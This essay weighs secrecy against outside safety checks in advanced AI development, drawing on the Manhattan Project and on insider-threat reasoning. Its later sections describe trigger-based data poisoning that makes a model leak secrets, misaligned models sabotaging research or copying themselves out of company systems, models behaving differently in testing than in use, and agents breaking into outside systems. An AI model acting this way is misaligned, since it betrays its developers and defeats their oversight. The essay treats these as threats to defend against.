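Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, question whether the bomb project is a sensible model for AI. Physicists had worked out the principles of fission before 1942, which left a difficult but well-defined engineering problem. Nobody has comparable principles for intelligence or an agreed test for AGI. The wartime project also brought leading scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, together under military control. It cost about $30 billion in recent prices, and fear of a German bomb made it urgent. Martin and Halina think AI is more like the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments later had to regulate.

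The point about money is out of date, because technology companies now spend more than that on AI data centres every year. The point about people still matters, particularly for secrecy. When Groves took over, few people knew how to build a bomb, whereas thousands of researchers in several countries already understand how to train a large AI model. A national project could protect its new methods and weights, but not the knowledge they depend on.

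A national AI project could not hide its existence for long. Data centres need large power supplies, and rivals would notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 when American work on nuclear fission disappeared from journals. At best, the project would be in the position of the American stealth programme after 1980, when the Soviet Union knew about the research but apparently not the precise designs.

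### Secrecy and outside safety checks

Researchers do not fully understand how advanced AI models work, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. If only a few dozen project employees can examine the model, they may miss a serious fault or feel unable to object. Bok made this argument about secret planning in general. Employees who do object may have little influence. Martin and Halina recall that a group of physicists at Chicago urged the government, without success, not to use the atomic bomb as a weapon. Secrecy also tends to outlast its original purpose. Wellerstein warns in *Restricted Data* that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast".

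Defenders of secrecy reply that openness can also make AI more dangerous. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the owner's safeguards or monitoring. Theft also shortens the leading developer's head start, and with less time it may skip safety work. A mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman supports this concern. In the model, a race becomes more dangerous when the competitors are hostile to each other and, if they know each other's progress, when they are close together.

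In *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, Jordan doubts that better security necessarily helps. He argues that few companies would pay to train a model if anyone could steal it, so security may encourage the AI race by protecting what the winner gains. This makes sense in his extreme case, but it is a weak argument about the present because companies have kept investing heavily despite imperfect security.

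Outside checks conflict with some kinds of secrecy more than others. An evaluator can test a model without copying its weights, and can usually publish the results without explaining how the company trained it. Keeping capabilities secret is harder to reconcile with outside checks, because a public warning about a new capability can help competitors, as the release of o1 did.

The number of people who know AI companies' secrets is growing. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a task force from several agencies to test models before their release. Companies' earlier promises to share information with the government were voluntary, and CNAS (2025), a security think tank, expected them to be insufficient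 as companies came to have more to lose from transparency. California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state.

These arrangements expose different amounts of secret information. An incident report need not describe any training methods, while an evaluator who sits among the researchers may overhear several. If 50 evaluators joined the 500 people who know a company's methods, and were as discreet as the staff, they would increase the risk of disclosure by about a tenth. Independent checks seem worth that added risk. An evaluator who moved between companies would be a greater risk, because they could learn the secrets of each one. Companies also need to secure the login accounts that outsiders use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's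 Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

### AI agents as holders

If AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know each method. A company that shared a new method with 100 people instead of 500 would cut the expected number of human leaks by four-fifths, provided each person was no more likely to talk. Former researchers would still remember the older methods.

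But the agents would themselves have access to the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show employees material from compartments they are not allowed to enter. A rival could also tamper with training data so that a model collects or sends out secrets when it receives a particular trigger. At their fourth level, a company would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.

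An AI agent might also take secrets without any rival's involvement. *Threat Model*, part of a draft standard for SL5, treats misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. According to the draft, many defences against states would also help against misaligned models, but specific measures are left to later versions. Companies have good reason not to wait for those versions, since agents broke into outside organizations' systems in 2026.

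Grimes's formula also becomes unreliable when the secret's holders are copies of one model, because it assumes that people leak independently. A trick that persuades one copy to reveal a method will probably work on the others. Giving each agent access to only one project could limit the damage, but it would also prevent the agent from combining ideas across projects, which is part of what makes it useful. The administrators who control the agents' permissions would then have broad access across projects, much as Snowden did as a systems administrator at the NSA.
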